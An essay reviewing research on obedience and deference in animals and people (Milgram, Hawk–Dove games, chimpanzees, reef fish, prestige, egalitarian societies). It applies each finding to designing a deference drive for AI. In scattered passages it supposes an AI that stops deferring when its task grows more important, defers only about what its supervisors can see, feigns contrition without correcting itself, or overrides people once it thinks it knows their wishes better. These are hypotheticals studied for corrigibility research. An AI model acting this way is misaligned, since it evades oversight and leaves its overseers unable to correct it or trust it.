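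Fred Prozi, Milgram's most vivid case, was an unemployed man of about 50 who protested repeatedly that he was not going to kill the man in the next room. He asked who would take responsibility if anything happened, and the experimenter said that he would. At 375 volts Prozi stood up and asked the experimenter to check on the learner, who had gone quiet. He asked again whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility. When the experimenter said yes, Prozi read out the remaining words as fast as he could and continued the shocks up to 450 volts.

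In the 1974 book, Milgram tried to explain why creatures that live in groups would have such a state. He drew on cybernetics, the science of regulation and control, and reasoned as if he were designing a machine.

1. Imagine an automaton that lives alone and regulates itself. When it runs short of food, an internal signal sends it to look for some.
2. Put several of them in one territory and they will treat each other as food. Each therefore needs an inhibitor, which checks impulses that would harm its own kind. In people, Milgram says, this is conscience.
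3. Now arrange them in a hierarchy, so that they can do together what none could do alone. If every automaton still ran every instruction past its own controls, they would work at cross purposes. Each must therefore have a way of suppressing its own control when a higher unit directs it.
4. The same automaton must sometimes act alone, so it has to be able to change from one mode to the other.

For Milgram, the agentic state was the human version of this change. He argued that conscience evolved to check a person's own impulses, so it does not check actions ordered by someone else. He thought people are born with a potential for obedience, as they are for language, rather than a simple instinct to obey, and that society develops this potential.

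Milgram's argument is loose as biology. It describes something a designer might need, but natural selection may have met that need in one or more other ways. To support the survival value of hierarchy, Milgram cites the wolf pack in which each animal feeds in order of rank, a picture that comes in good part from Schenkel's studies of captive packs. Coordination also does not require anyone to suppress conscience completely. The players in an orchestra, for example, can follow the conductor while remaining able to walk out.

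The suppressor Milgram proposed would also be a bad design for corrigibility, because it disables the check against harming others whenever an authority gives an order. An AI built this way would carry out any order and could not act as a conscientious objector.

### The theory against the table

Milgram proposed a fair test of his concept of the agentic state. In a passage that Watters reprints in *Authoritarianism and the Agentic State (and Andor)*, Milgram writes that the concept is useful if it makes the laboratory observations more coherent and superfluous otherwise.

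Several of the results are consistent with one another. Almost everyone obeyed when someone else pressed the switch, as we would expect if people stop because they feel responsible. Obedience fell sharply when the orders came from a man with no authority. In the coin-toss version, the response even looks all-or-nothing, since all but one of the participants either stopped when the experimenter in the chair demanded it or ignored him entirely.

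Obedience fell from 65% when the learner was in the next room to 30% when he was within reach, which is hard to explain if orders bypass conscience. Obedient participants also reported slightly more tension than defiant ones, though they should have been calmer if they had handed over responsibility. Some kept trying to help the learner. Elinor Rosenblum, who went to 450 volts, stressed the right answers as she read them out, hoping he would notice. The participants who pressed the lowest switch and lied about it had surely not adopted the experimenter's goals.

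Milgram answered that a laboratory has only modest authority, so it puts people only partly into the agentic state, and their tension is a sign of the autonomy they still have. This may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to refute. He could not measure the agentic state separately from the obedience it was supposed to explain, so he could attribute any result to a deeper or shallower state.

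In 1963 Milgram had offered a simpler explanation, a conflict between two ingrained dispositions, one against harming people and one towards obeying legitimate authorities. The first gets stronger when the victim is closer, and the second gets weaker when the experimenter leaves the room. This explains most of the results in the table, and the trembling, without a suppressor. The two accounts have different implications for designing a deference drive. A suppressor, once triggered, should produce much the same obedience however strongly other dispositions oppose the order, whereas a disposition that competes with others will lose whenever they are strong enough. Milgram's results seem mostly to fit the account based on competing dispositions.

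### A puppy and two groups of nurses

Critics could object that Milgram's participants had seen through the hoax. In 1972 the psychologists Charles Sheridan and Richard King used a real victim, a puppy. Students watched it as they gave it real shocks, which were weaker than the labels claimed but strong enough to make it yelp and howl. All 13 women and 7 of the 13 men went to the end of the scale. Since disbelief can't explain this result, it is a less convincing explanation of Milgram's. But the victim was an animal, and some students may have thought of shocking animals as a normal part of laboratory science.

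The other common objection was that people obey in a psychology laboratory because the setting is unfamiliar and they don't know the rules. One of Milgram's own participants, a nurse named Karen Dontz, made a similar point. She told Milgram's interviewer that she had been more nervous in the experiment than on the ward, because in a hospital she knew her rights. These included the right to question a doctor's order, which she had used about once in six years.

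The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested nurses at work in a study published in 1966. A man telephoned the ward, gave the name of a doctor the nurse didn't know, and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, the drug was not on the approved list, and hospital rules did not allow such orders by telephone. Of 22 nurses, 21 prepared the dose and were on their way to the patient when an observer stopped them. The capsules were harmless. When the researchers described the situation to another group of nurses, nearly all said they would have refused, a prediction about as inaccurate as that of Milgram's psychiatrists.

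Ninety-five percent of the nurses in Hofling's study obeyed an order given by telephone, compared with fewer than a quarter of Milgram's participants. The nurses probably had less reason to refuse. Unlike Milgram's participants, they heard nobody screaming. They had never heard of the drug, Astroten, because Hofling had made it up, and they could assume that the doctor knew something they didn't. Their compliance may have been closer to trust in an expert than to obedience against conscience.

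Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a different version in 1977. The order was again for an overdose, but the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew well. The caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, and the nurses were free to consult one another. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give it. Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, so their study can't show whether the nurses refused because they knew the drug or because they had someone to ask.

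## Submission as a judgement of relative strength, 1973 to 2007

Milgram's participants gave way to a man who could do nothing to them if they refused. The animals that biologists studied from the 1970s onwards mostly gave way because they would probably have lost more by fighting than the prize was worth.

This view began as an objection to explanations like Lorenz's. He had argued that wolves would have exterminated themselves if nothing restrained them from biting, and other biologists agreed that restraint exists because species need it. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) replied in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* that natural selection only rarely works for the good of a species. A gene for reckless fighting will spread if its carriers leave more offspring than their neighbours, whatever happens to the species. So if male snakes wrestle without using their fangs, and a mule deer holds back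 when its opponent turns and exposes a flank, the restraint ought to benefit the animal that shows it.

### Hawks, Mice and Doves

To find out whether it could, Maynard Smith and Price programmed five styles of fighting and simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury. If it avoided serious injury, it also gained up to 20 points for the time and energy it saved in a short contest. All the animals were equally strong. A Hawk used dangerous tactics until it was badly injured or its opponent left. A Mouse never used dangerous tactics, and ran away as soon as its opponent used them. A Retaliator fought mildly unless its opponent used dangerous tactics, and then used them too.

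When two Hawks met, each lost 19.5 points on average. A Mouse that met a Hawk gained 19.5, because it ran away at once and saved its time, so animals that yield would spread in a population of Hawks. But a population of Mice would not last either, since a Hawk averaged 80 points against a Mouse and Mice averaged only 29 against each other. Retaliators were stable in the sense that no rare newcomer would do better than them, although a Mouse would do equally well.

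The result depends on how much an animal loses by retreating. If running away were as harmful as a serious injury, Hawk would be the best strategy. Maynard Smith and Price compared this to a species whose males get a single fight in their lives. *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990) analysed contests in which animals can die, and found that one important factor was the value of the prize relative to the value of the animal's future, so an animal that can expect little from its future has little reason to submit.

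Better known is a simpler version with two strategies, which Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, set out. A Hawk escalates until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. If the prize is worth 4 and injury costs 10, the average payoffs to the animal named on the left are these:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
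| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

Two Hawks each have an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, which averages −3. Two Doves each win half the time, which averages 2. Each type does better when the other is common, so the population settles where the two do equally well. That happens when animals escalate in a fraction V/C of their contests, where V is the value of the prize and C is the loss from injury. Here the fraction is 40%, and every animal averages 1.2. A population of Doves would average 2, but a single Hawk among them would get 4, so Hawks would spread. Selection in this game produces some restraint, though less than would be best for the group.

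The game does not explain why the winning wolf spares the loser, which was the part of the story that interested Lorenz most. In both versions the contest ends as soon as one animal retreats, so the winner never has a chance to kill the loser. It may have no reason to anyway, since it already has the prize and a cornered rival can still bite.

### A price for yielding

Real rivals are seldom equally strong, and in 1974 the British biologist Geoffrey Parker added differences in strength to the theory of animal contests. Biologists have since called an animal's capacity to win a contest its resource-holding potential. *Resource Holding Potential* (Allen and Krofel, 2018) defines it by the physical and physiological traits that affect whether an animal wins. *So we all choose our own assessment rules?* (Parker, 2019), which looks back on the 1974 paper, lists four quantities that may decide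 a contest between two animals: the fighting ability of each and the value of the resource to each.

Take an animal facing a rival who is certain to fight. The resource is worth V = 4, defeat costs C = 10, and x is the animal's chance of winning. On average, fighting pays

xV − (1 − x)C

and yielding pays 0. Fighting is therefore better only when x is above C/(V + C), which here is 10/14, or about 0.71.

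| Chance of winning | Value of the resource | What fighting pays | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | −5.8 | Yield |
| 0.8 | 4 | +1.2 | Fight |
| 0.3 | 30 | +2 | Fight |

The second row might describe the animal in the first row a year later, after it has grown. The third might describe it in a famine, when the same piece of food could save its life. In both cases it stops deferring because the numbers that go into its rule have changed, while the rule and its motives have stayed the same. Animals don't do this sum, but natural selection would have left them with a rule of thumb, such as "back off if the rival is bigger, unless you're starving", that gives roughly the same answers.

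An AI with a drive copied from such an animal could therefore stop deferring because its task had become more important, even if the AI had not become any stronger.

An animal with a 60% chance of winning is the stronger of the two, but its expected gain from fighting is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6. Its chance is below the threshold of 0.71, so it should still yield to a rival that is certain to fight. Maynard Smith and Parker found that this allows a stable rule by which the stronger animal always gives way. If every weaker animal fights and every stronger one retreats, a stronger animal that breaks the rule gets into a fight in which it can expect to lose more than it gains. Maynard Smith and Parker called such rules paradoxical and doubted that they occur in nature. Wherever one is stable, the ordinary rule, by which the weaker animal gives way, is also stable and more likely to evolve.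 The paradoxical rule also fails once the stronger animal's chance of winning rises above 0.71, so it could not restrain an agent that was nearly sure to win.

### Deferring to the first comer

Two equally matched animals can settle a contest by which of them arrived first. The rule "fight if you were first, retreat if you were second" is stable because an intruder that breaks it faces an owner who will fight, and with the numbers above the intruder would lose 3 on average.

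Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment by Hans Kummer on hamadryas baboons, a species in which a male keeps one or more females to himself. Kummer put a male and an unfamiliar female together for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When he let the second male in, that male avoided conflict and left the female to the first. Kummer later reversed the males' roles, using another female, and again the second to arrive held back. Unless the two males were exactly equal in strength, the stronger one deferred in one of the tests. The evidence comes from a single pair of males, though, and the first to arrive may have had slightly more to lose because he had already spent effort on the female.

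Male swallowtail butterflies in California hold hilltops, where females come to mate, and a newcomer usually leaves when the occupant challenges him. An experimenter named Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in darkness on the other's days. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they had a long, damaging fight. Both were established occupants by then, so the rule that the newcomer leaves could not settle the contest.

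### Finding out who is stronger

Maynard Smith and Parker imagined two rams butting heads in rounds to show how an animal might discover its chance of winning. The prize is worth 10, and losing the first, second, third, fourth and fifth rounds reduces a ram's payoff by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the better ram wins every round, the stable strategy is to leave after losing the first, because a ram that loses once can infer that it is weaker. If the better ram wins 90% of rounds, the stable strategy is to leave after losing the second, and if it wins 70%, after losing the third. When the two are evenly matched, a ram cannot use a loss to predict the next round. The stable outcome is then a mixture in which 28% leave if they lose the first round and 72% are prepared to go on to the fourth.

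Some animals can compare themselves with a rival without fighting. When funnel-web spiders contest a web, they vibrate it, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter spider retreats. An experimenter can turn the likely loser into the winner by gluing a small lead weight to its back. The added weight presumably doesn't make the spider fight better, so its rival is deferring to a cue that usually accompanies strength. But not every loser is necessarily comparing itself with its rival. Briffa and Elwood (2008) point out that theories of contests differ over what information the opponents use, and an animal that quits when it is tired will also tend to lose to stronger ones.

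Animals can fake cues of strength. Maynard Smith and Parker calculated that animals which look one size larger than they are, but still back down as their true size requires, would always spread through a population of honest animals. Selection would then also favour animals that could detect the bluff, so a mane or a ruff of hair can be relied on to win deference only until rivals evolve that ability.

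### Winners and losers

Past fights are another source of information. In many species, an animal that has just lost is more likely to yield in its next contest, even to a new opponent, and one that has just won is more likely to press on. Biologists call these the loser effect and the winner effect. Repeated losses alone don't prove a loser effect, because a weak animal will keep losing anyway. Experimenters therefore assign the first result by pairing some animals with a much larger rival and others with a much smaller one. They then match all the animals against opponents of their own size.

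An invented example shows why a single loss might matter. Suppose a young fish is equally likely to be strong, and beat an average rival 80% of the time, or weak, and win only 20% of the time. Its overall chance of winning is 50%. If winning is worth 12 and losing is worth −10, the expected value of fighting is +1. After the fish loses a fight, the probability that it is strong falls to 20%, and its chance of beating the next average rival falls to 32%. The expected value of fighting is now about −3, so the fish should yield, even to a rival it has never met.

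A fish that always yields learns nothing more about its strength, so it may go on yielding long after it has become strong. In 1997 Gordon Schuett reported something similar in male copperhead snakes, among which previous losers gave way even to smaller rivals. Under the theory, this is one of the few ways a stronger animal would defer to a weaker one, and it depends on the stronger animal underestimating its own strength.

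The effect of losing can also disappear without the animal becoming any stronger. Crickets that have lost a fight normally avoid others for hours, but Hans Hofmann and Paul Stevenson found in 2000 that a short flight makes losers ready to fight again. An unrelated experience can evidently reset the state that keeps a loser submissive. Later work in mice has traced that state partly to particular neurons.

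Animals of some species also learn by watching others fight, and change how they treat the contestants afterwards. Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, added such bystanders to the Hawk–Dove game and showed that some eavesdropping is advantageous whenever the harm from losing a fight exceeds the value of the resource. A strong animal can therefore receive deference from rivals it has never fought.

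### A greeting withheld

Schjelderup-Ebbe's hens deferred to individuals they remembered. Maynard Smith and Parker's theory left out previous experience with the same opponent, so they warned that rank orders are not direct evidence for it. The Dutch primatologist Frans de Waal saw what happens between animals that know each other when their relative strength shifts. He observed this in a chimpanzee colony at the zoo in Arnhem and described it in *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982).

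A subordinate chimpanzee greets a superior by crouching and grunting, and the superior almost never does the same in return, so de Waal could use these greetings to tell who formally outranked whom. In 1976 Luit, the second-ranking male, stopped greeting the leader, Yeroen. He then began to challenge Yeroen openly, and by the end of the struggle Yeroen was greeting Luit.

Luit could have kept greeting Yeroen until he was ready to take over, but he stopped earlier. One possible reason is that the contest involved other chimpanzees. The adult females supported Yeroen, and a third male, Nikkie, helped Luit by harassing them. Males who need allies may have to advertise a challenge, and spotted hyenas also owe their ranks largely to allies. An AI that needed no supporters would have less reason to give such a warning. The evidence here also comes from one takeover in one captive colony, which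 the loser could not leave.

### Food the dominant could not see

Jane Goodall described a chimpanzee that had noticed fruit in a tree but neither looked at it nor took it until the others had left. Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, tested this kind of behaviour experimentally. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. When the dominant could easily see and reach both, it usually took both. In the critical trials, a barrier hid one piece from the dominant but not from the subordinate, and the subordinate got a small head start so that it had to choose before it could see where the dominant was going. Subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than the visible one. Call (2001), in *Chimpanzee social cognition*, reports that this preference disappeared when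 the barrier was transparent.

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, then asked whether subordinates keep track of what a rival saw earlier. The subordinate always watched a person hide a piece of fruit. The dominant sometimes watched too, and at other times its door stayed closed. Eight of the nine subordinates got more food when the dominant had not seen the hiding place, and the ninth got the same amount in both conditions. Subordinates also took more when the experimenters replaced the dominant that had watched with one that hadn't. In a third experiment, subordinates chose between two hidden pieces, only one of which the dominant had seen someone hide, and showed no reliable preference.

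The dominant's door was closed in every condition when the subordinate chose. But when the dominant knew where the food was, some subordinates stayed in their own cage for the full thirty seconds, though the way to the food was open. They were deferring to a rival who wasn't there yet but soon would be. The dominants also stopped trying to get food once a subordinate had it. This restraint resembles the baboons' respect for the first comer more than a ranking by strength.

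Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, tested seven chimpanzees in Louisiana and reproduced only half of the original result. A subordinate that finished with one piece of food usually had the hidden one, as before. But when they scored which piece it reached for first, three of the six subordinates favoured the hidden piece and three the visible one. Subordinates ended up with the hidden piece mainly because the dominant came in and took the visible one. In further experiments, some subordinates tended to go first to food behind a barrier whether or not it blocked the rival's view, so they may simply have preferred to eat out of the way.

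The Louisiana arena was slightly smaller than the original, and the pieces of food were closer together. In 2007 members of the original team replied with new tests, in which subordinates preferred the hidden food in some layouts but not others. They suggested that the layout changes how intense the competition is, and therefore which tactic works best. The ability to judge what a rival perceives is limited. Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees do not take into account what others can hear*, found no sign that chimpanzees allow for a competitor's hearing, and Krachun (2009) notes that the barrier test gave no evidence that capuchin monkeys understand seeing. But in a competitive task in *The goggles experiment*, chimpanzees used their own experience of looking through an object to infer what a rival could see through it.

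Although the two teams disagreed about what chimpanzees understand, their results agree fairly well that subordinates eat whatever the dominant misses. Where subordinates held back, fear seems the most likely reason. In one of the Louisiana experiments, a female called Jadine, who competed only against the dominant male Apollo, never reached for food before he came in. None of this suggests that subordinates respect rank when the dominant can't see them. If the original team is right, intelligence makes deference even less reliable, because a subordinate that can tell exactly what its superior has seen needs to defer only about those things.

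### Fish that stay small

All the deference so far ends when the subordinate grows strong enough. Some coral-reef fish avoid that point by not growing.

Clown anemonefish live in small groups, each in its own sea anemone. The largest fish is the breeding female, the second largest is the breeding male, and the rest do not breed. When the female dies, the male changes sex and takes her place, and each fish below moves up one rank. Peter Buston reported in 2003 that the fish in these groups differ in size by regular steps, and that each subordinate adjusts its growth to stay a step smaller than the fish above it. A subordinate that came too close in size would become a rival, and its superiors might drive it out of the anemone. Few evicted fish survive for long, because they depend on the anemone's stinging tentacles for protection from predators.

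Marian Wong and her colleagues tested the threat more directly in 2007, in a small goby that lives in coral and also queues to breed. They staged contests between fish of neighbouring rank. A subordinate much smaller than its superior was usually safe, but one that had grown to nearly the same length ran a high risk of eviction. In undisturbed groups, subordinates slowed their growth as they approached that size. Evictions were therefore rare, and an observer who only counted attacks would have missed the threat that kept the peace.

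Of the animals in this literature, these fish come closest to what a designer of deferential AI might want, since they limit their own strength before it can become a problem. But a subordinate holds back because a larger fish can evict it and because waiting its turn may eventually make it a breeder, and it starts growing again when a place opens above it.

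## Human appeasement and freely given deference, 1993 to 2018

People also have postures for giving way, and some resemble the animals'. A student who trips on her way to the front of a lecture hall looks down, half smiles and turns her head aside, much as Tinbergen's gulls turned theirs, although nobody is about to attack her.

### Embarrassment and shame

In *Signs of Appeasement*, the psychologist Dacher Keltner (1995) reported five studies of whether embarrassment has its own display. He filmed people just after they had held an awkward facial expression as instructed by an experimenter, and coded their eye, mouth and head movements. *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions*, a textbook chapter, gives a timeline of the display, which lasts about five seconds. The gaze drops at about one second and stays down until the end. At about two seconds, the eyes shift, the head begins to turn away, and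 the person tries to control a smile, such as by pressing the lips together. The smile appears anyway at about three seconds. The person stops trying to control it at about four seconds, and the head stays turned away until about five.

Observers could tell displays of embarrassment from amusement and other emotions. They did better, and saw more emotion, when the embarrassed person was a woman or African American than when the person was a man or white. Keltner had predicted this because he hypothesized that people more readily notice appeasement in members of lower-status groups.

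People showing shame lower their head and gaze, slump, speak less and don't smile. *The evolution of shame and its display* compares this to the submission displays of animals that are losing a contest, and notes that adults blind from birth show it too. Since they can't have copied a posture they have never seen, this is better evidence for an innate component than anything Lorenz had for wolves. Embarrassment and shame also seem to have slightly different uses. According to *Are there non-verbal signals of guilt?*, embarrassment repairs relations after transgressions in general, and shame repairs them after transgressions against rank.

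Both claims depend on the displays softening other people's judgement. In 1982 Gün Semin and Antony Manstead showed people a film of a supermarket shopper knocking over a stack of toilet rolls, and viewers judged him more favourably if he looked embarrassed than if he stayed calm. One reason may be that embarrassment is evidence of a person's character. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Keltner reported in 2012 that students who looked more embarrassed while recounting an embarrassing moment gave more away in a sharing game, and that observers trusted embarrassed people more.

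Everyone could see that the shopper had only had an accident. When it is unclear whether somebody has done wrong, looking embarrassed can make matters worse. Peter de Jong and colleagues found in 2003 that people who read about ambiguous incidents took a blush as a sign of guilt. Even when showing shame works, observers think the person has lost status. Showing embarrassment or shame also doesn't commit anyone to behaving differently. An AI that looked contrite whenever a supervisor was annoyed might often be forgiven without correcting anything.

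### Depression as yielding that cannot end

The British psychiatrist John Price suggested in 1967 that depression may have evolved from the state of an animal that has lost rank. In the 1990s Price, the psychiatrist Leon Sloman, the psychologist Paul Gilbert and others developed this idea into the hypothesis of an involuntary subordinate strategy, an automatic response to defeat. Under this hypothesis, the response stops the loser from attacking again, signals to the winner that the loser is no longer a threat, and lowers the loser's mood and ambitions until the loser accepts the result.

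In their account this state is normally short, ending when the loser accepts the new arrangement or gets away. A man who loses a power struggle at work might feel wretched for a fortnight and then settle into his lesser job or find another one. If he can't accept the defeat and can't afford to leave, the response continues, and on this hypothesis the result is depression. Gilbert called the blocked urge to escape arrested flight. Lorenz's turkey, which lay under a peacock that went on kicking it, was in a similar position.

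Some evidence supports this. Gilbert and Steven Allan (1998) wrote questionnaires to measure feelings of defeat and entrapment, and found that both were closely correlated with depression among students and patients. George Brown and colleagues had reported in 1995 that, among women in London, humiliating or entrapping events were more likely than loss alone to precede depression. Brown's finding is stronger evidence than the questionnaires, since depressed people may report feeling defeated because they are depressed.

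The hypothesis that depression signals submission after a defeat has trouble explaining why people become depressed after a death, when they haven't lost to anybody. Depressed people are also often irritable with those around them, which is a poor way to signal submission. The hypothesis is hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any long depression to some defeat that the patient hasn't accepted. It seems most plausible for people who are controlled by someone else, such as a woman who can't leave a violent husband. The anthropologist Edward Hagen instead interprets the withdrawal as something close to a strike, in which a person with little power holds back cooperation until others offer better terms.

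If it is right even about them, a drive to yield needs a condition that switches it off as well as one that switches it on. A supervisor who wants an AI to stop one task still wants it to work on later tasks.

### Why learners defer to the skilled

Embarrassment, shame and the response to defeat are all ways of yielding to someone who might do harm. People also defer to others they have no reason to fear. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued that this kind of deference evolved because people learn so much from each other.

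A young man who wants to hunt would need years to work out how to track an antelope by himself, so he does better to copy the best hunter in camp. Tracking is hard to copy from a distance, so he needs to walk behind the hunter, see what he looks at and ask questions. But the hunter has other admirers and limited time, so the young man carries things, brings gifts, praises, listens and lets the hunter have his way. In return for this useful company, the hunter gives him access. Henrich and Gil-White think that natural selection therefore favoured people who were disposed to defer in exchange for access, even to the point of sycophancy.

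A newcomer who knows nothing about hunting can't tell who is good at it, but he can see whom everyone else listens to. Following their lead saves him a lot of time if they have judged well. If they haven't, a mediocre hunter can gain more and more deference because each person is relying on the rest.

Dominance, in this theory, is rank that rests on fear. Deference to a feared man should look different from deference to a skilled one. People watch a feared man in quick glances, because he could take a stare as a challenge. They keep out of his way and do what he demands without wanting to be like him. They look openly at a skilled man, gather round him and copy his methods, often his opinions, and sometimes habits that have nothing to do with his success, since a learner can't easily tell which habits matter. According to *Children's understanding of dominance and prestige in China and the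 UK*, people defer to the dominant to avoid a confrontation they would probably lose, and to the prestigious because being near them is a chance to learn.

Real relationships mix appeasement and freely given deference. One pupil may obey a teacher out of fear, because she controls marks and punishments, while another defers to her out of admiration.

### Strangers planning for the moon

Some psychologists doubted that adults could gain influence by intimidation, while others thought intimidation was the basis of rank. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) tested whether dominance and prestige could both bring influence within the same group.

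Researchers put 191 students at the University of British Columbia into 36 groups of four to six strangers, all men or all women. Each student first ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a single ranking, and a good one would earn each member $5. Afterwards the students rated each other's dominance, using statements such as "I'm afraid of him/her", and prestige, using statements such as "I respect and admire him/her".

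The researchers measured influence in three ways. The students rated it, two outsiders rated it from video, and the researchers calculated how close the group's final list came to each student's private list. The table gives correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect relation.

| | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, rated by the group | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, rated by outsiders | 0.57 | 0.38 |
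| Closeness of the group's list to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| How much the group liked the student | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Dominance and prestige were uncorrelated (0.01), so feared students were no more or less likely to be admired. Students higher in either trait tended to have more influence, even after the researchers controlled for how much the group liked them.

The correlations in the first two rows are large, but they concern how influential students seemed. A correlation of 0.17 means that dominance and prestige each accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how close students' lists were to the group's. The average student's list differed from the group's by about 38 places, added up over all the items, and a student who scored one point above the group average on either seven-point scale was about four places closer. When the outsiders' ratings of dominance and prestige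 replaced the students' own, neither was reliably related to the final list.

The students may also have felt little fear. The average dominance score was 2.3 out of 7, and no one in the room could punish anyone. The scale may have mostly measured pushiness. The students gave their ratings after the discussion, when they already knew who had led it, so some of the admiration may have resulted from the influence.

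In a second study, 59 other students wore eye trackers while they watched two minutes of clips from these meetings. They looked about two seconds longer at a person for each extra point of either dominance or prestige, even after the researchers controlled for how much that person talked and where he or she sat. The prediction that people avoid staring at those they fear could still hold, because the people in the clips couldn't notice being watched, as Cheng and colleagues also point out.

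The experiment compared lists the students had made privately beforehand with a public list they made together, so it can't show whether those who gave way had been persuaded or had just stopped arguing. That distinction is the most useful thing to know for a deference drive. In theory, people move their opinions towards those of someone they admire, and also go along with that person's wishes when they still disagree, to stay in favour.

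### Followers who restrain their leaders

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the American anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) proposed that people in many small societies live roughly as political equals, at least among adult men, because followers deliberately keep their leaders down. The equality puzzled him because chimpanzees, gorillas, and people in kingdoms and states all have marked hierarchies. Other anthropologists had explained it by circumstances. Nomads, for example, can't carry much property, so no one gets rich. Boehm pointed out that egalitarian societies also include settled farmers and herders.

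He surveyed descriptions of small societies from around the world and repeatedly found the same sort of response to a bossy man. People criticise him, laugh at him, ignore his orders or move away. If that fails, they may remove him from his position, and in extreme cases they kill him. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* lists several such killings. The !Kung of southern Africa might execute extremely aggressive men. The Iliaura of Australia handed over a quarrelsome man with a reputation for magic to a vengeance party from another people. After contact with Europeans, the Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders.

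Boehm called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy. A leader who could beat any single follower holds back because the followers together are stronger than he is. Boehm also noted that a community can easily kill a man only if he has no bodyguards or loyal police. So the restraint works as long as the leader's power still depends on the people he leads.

It is also unclear whether leaders come to share the ethos. A survey of this kind can show that groups punish bossiness, but it provides little evidence of what a man would do if they couldn't. *Egalitarianism among hunter-gatherers* (2026) describes a related experiment on food with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Researchers gave 117 adults either more or less than an unnamed campmate and let them give or take. Participants chose in private interviews away from camp, knowing that their choices would be anonymous, and many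 were content with inequality when it favoured them. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) explain the relative equality of such societies largely by self-interest, with people demanding their share and guarding their independence. On that view, sharing in camp depends a good deal on neighbours who can see the food and ask for some.

### What infants expect

If deference has an innate basis in people, small children ought to show signs of it. In 2011 Lotte Thomsen and colleagues showed infants cartoons in which a large block and a small one, each with a face, crossed a platform in opposite directions and bumped into each other until one bowed and moved aside. Infants of 10 to 13 months, but not those of 8 months, looked longer when the large block gave way, which researchers take as a sign of surprise. Anthea Pun and colleagues reported in 2016 that infants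 under a year old also expect a character from a larger group to prevail, a simple form of the numerical disadvantage that Boehm's leaders face.

These infants had spent most of a year among much bigger people who could pick them up at will, so they may have learned what to expect. The results also concern what infants think others will do, so they aren't evidence of a drive to yield.

Ashley Thomas and colleagues (2018) tested which of two puppets toddlers aged 21 to 31 months preferred after a conflict. The puppets blocked each other's way until one bowed and let the other pass. Most toddlers then reached for the puppet that had got its way. But when it won by knocking the other down, most reached for the loser. Christopher Krupenye and Brian Hare found in the same year that bonobos tend to prefer an individual that hinders another to one that helps, so the toddlers' dislike of force may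 be a human trait. The toddlers' choices fit the idea that people grant rank willingly to some winners and resent others, though a puppet that gets its way hasn't shown any skill.

Also in 2018, Francesco Margoni, Renée Baillargeon and Luca Surian tested whether 21-month-olds expect people to keep obeying someone who has left. The infants watched cartoon characters obey an order, either from a leader they had treated with respect or from a bully who had hit them. The leader or bully then left. Infants looked longer if the characters stopped obeying the absent leader, suggesting that they had expected obedience to continue. When the bully left, they looked equally long whether or not the characters kept obeying, but they did expect obedience when the bully stayed and could still hurt anyone who disobeyed. Children this young seem to expect obedience to last longer without supervision when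 it comes from respect than when it comes from fear, though the study did not test whether it does.

### Prestige and the five questions

Prestige deference begins with the belief that someone is better at something worth learning. A person may form that belief by watching a hunter bring home meat, or by noticing that a crowd has gathered round him. Deference should go to whoever has the relevant skill, which fits some findings from outside the laboratory. Members of existing groups later gave more prestige, though not more dominance, to people they had said they would like to learn from. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a clever professor has little say in an amateur football team. A designer would want an AI to defer to its supervisors because of their role, and the people in that role may not be the most skilled.

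Prestige can override laziness, pride and a person's own opinion, but only up to a point, because people defer in exchange for the chance to learn. A learner who can get the same lesson elsewhere with less flattery will probably go there.

Freely given deference should hold up fairly well when nobody is watching. A young hunter who has copied a skilled hunter's way of setting snares will use it when he is alone, since he wants to catch something. But a learner who only wants access to the skilled hunter has no reason to keep up praise and gifts in private, because they win access only if the skilled hunter knows about them. He might continue if he has come to care what the skilled hunter thinks of him, a motive close to what Byrnes calls approval reward.

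Physical strength hardly matters in freely given deference. A man of twenty can defer to a hunter of sixty whom he could easily knock down, and the old man needs no allies to make him do it. Animals that yield to stronger rivals show nothing similar. But this deference still depends on relative ability. Once the young man finds that he tracks better than his teacher, he has no further reason to follow the old man's advice about antelope, though affection or habit may keep him respectful.

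What people themselves want might be the last subject they judge better than an AI does. An AI could defer to them on that even after it had surpassed them at everything else. It would stop if it came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that it understood their wishes better than they did.

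## Cases in which the stronger party yields, 1999 to the present

A healthy adult spotted hyena usually gives way to a smaller or badly wounded one whose mother ranked higher than its own. An AI more capable than its supervisors would have to yield in a similar way, so cases like this are more relevant than the ordinary ones, in which the weaker animal yields. Other examples are large dogs that obey owners they could injure and parents who get up at night for a baby.

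### Rank by birth

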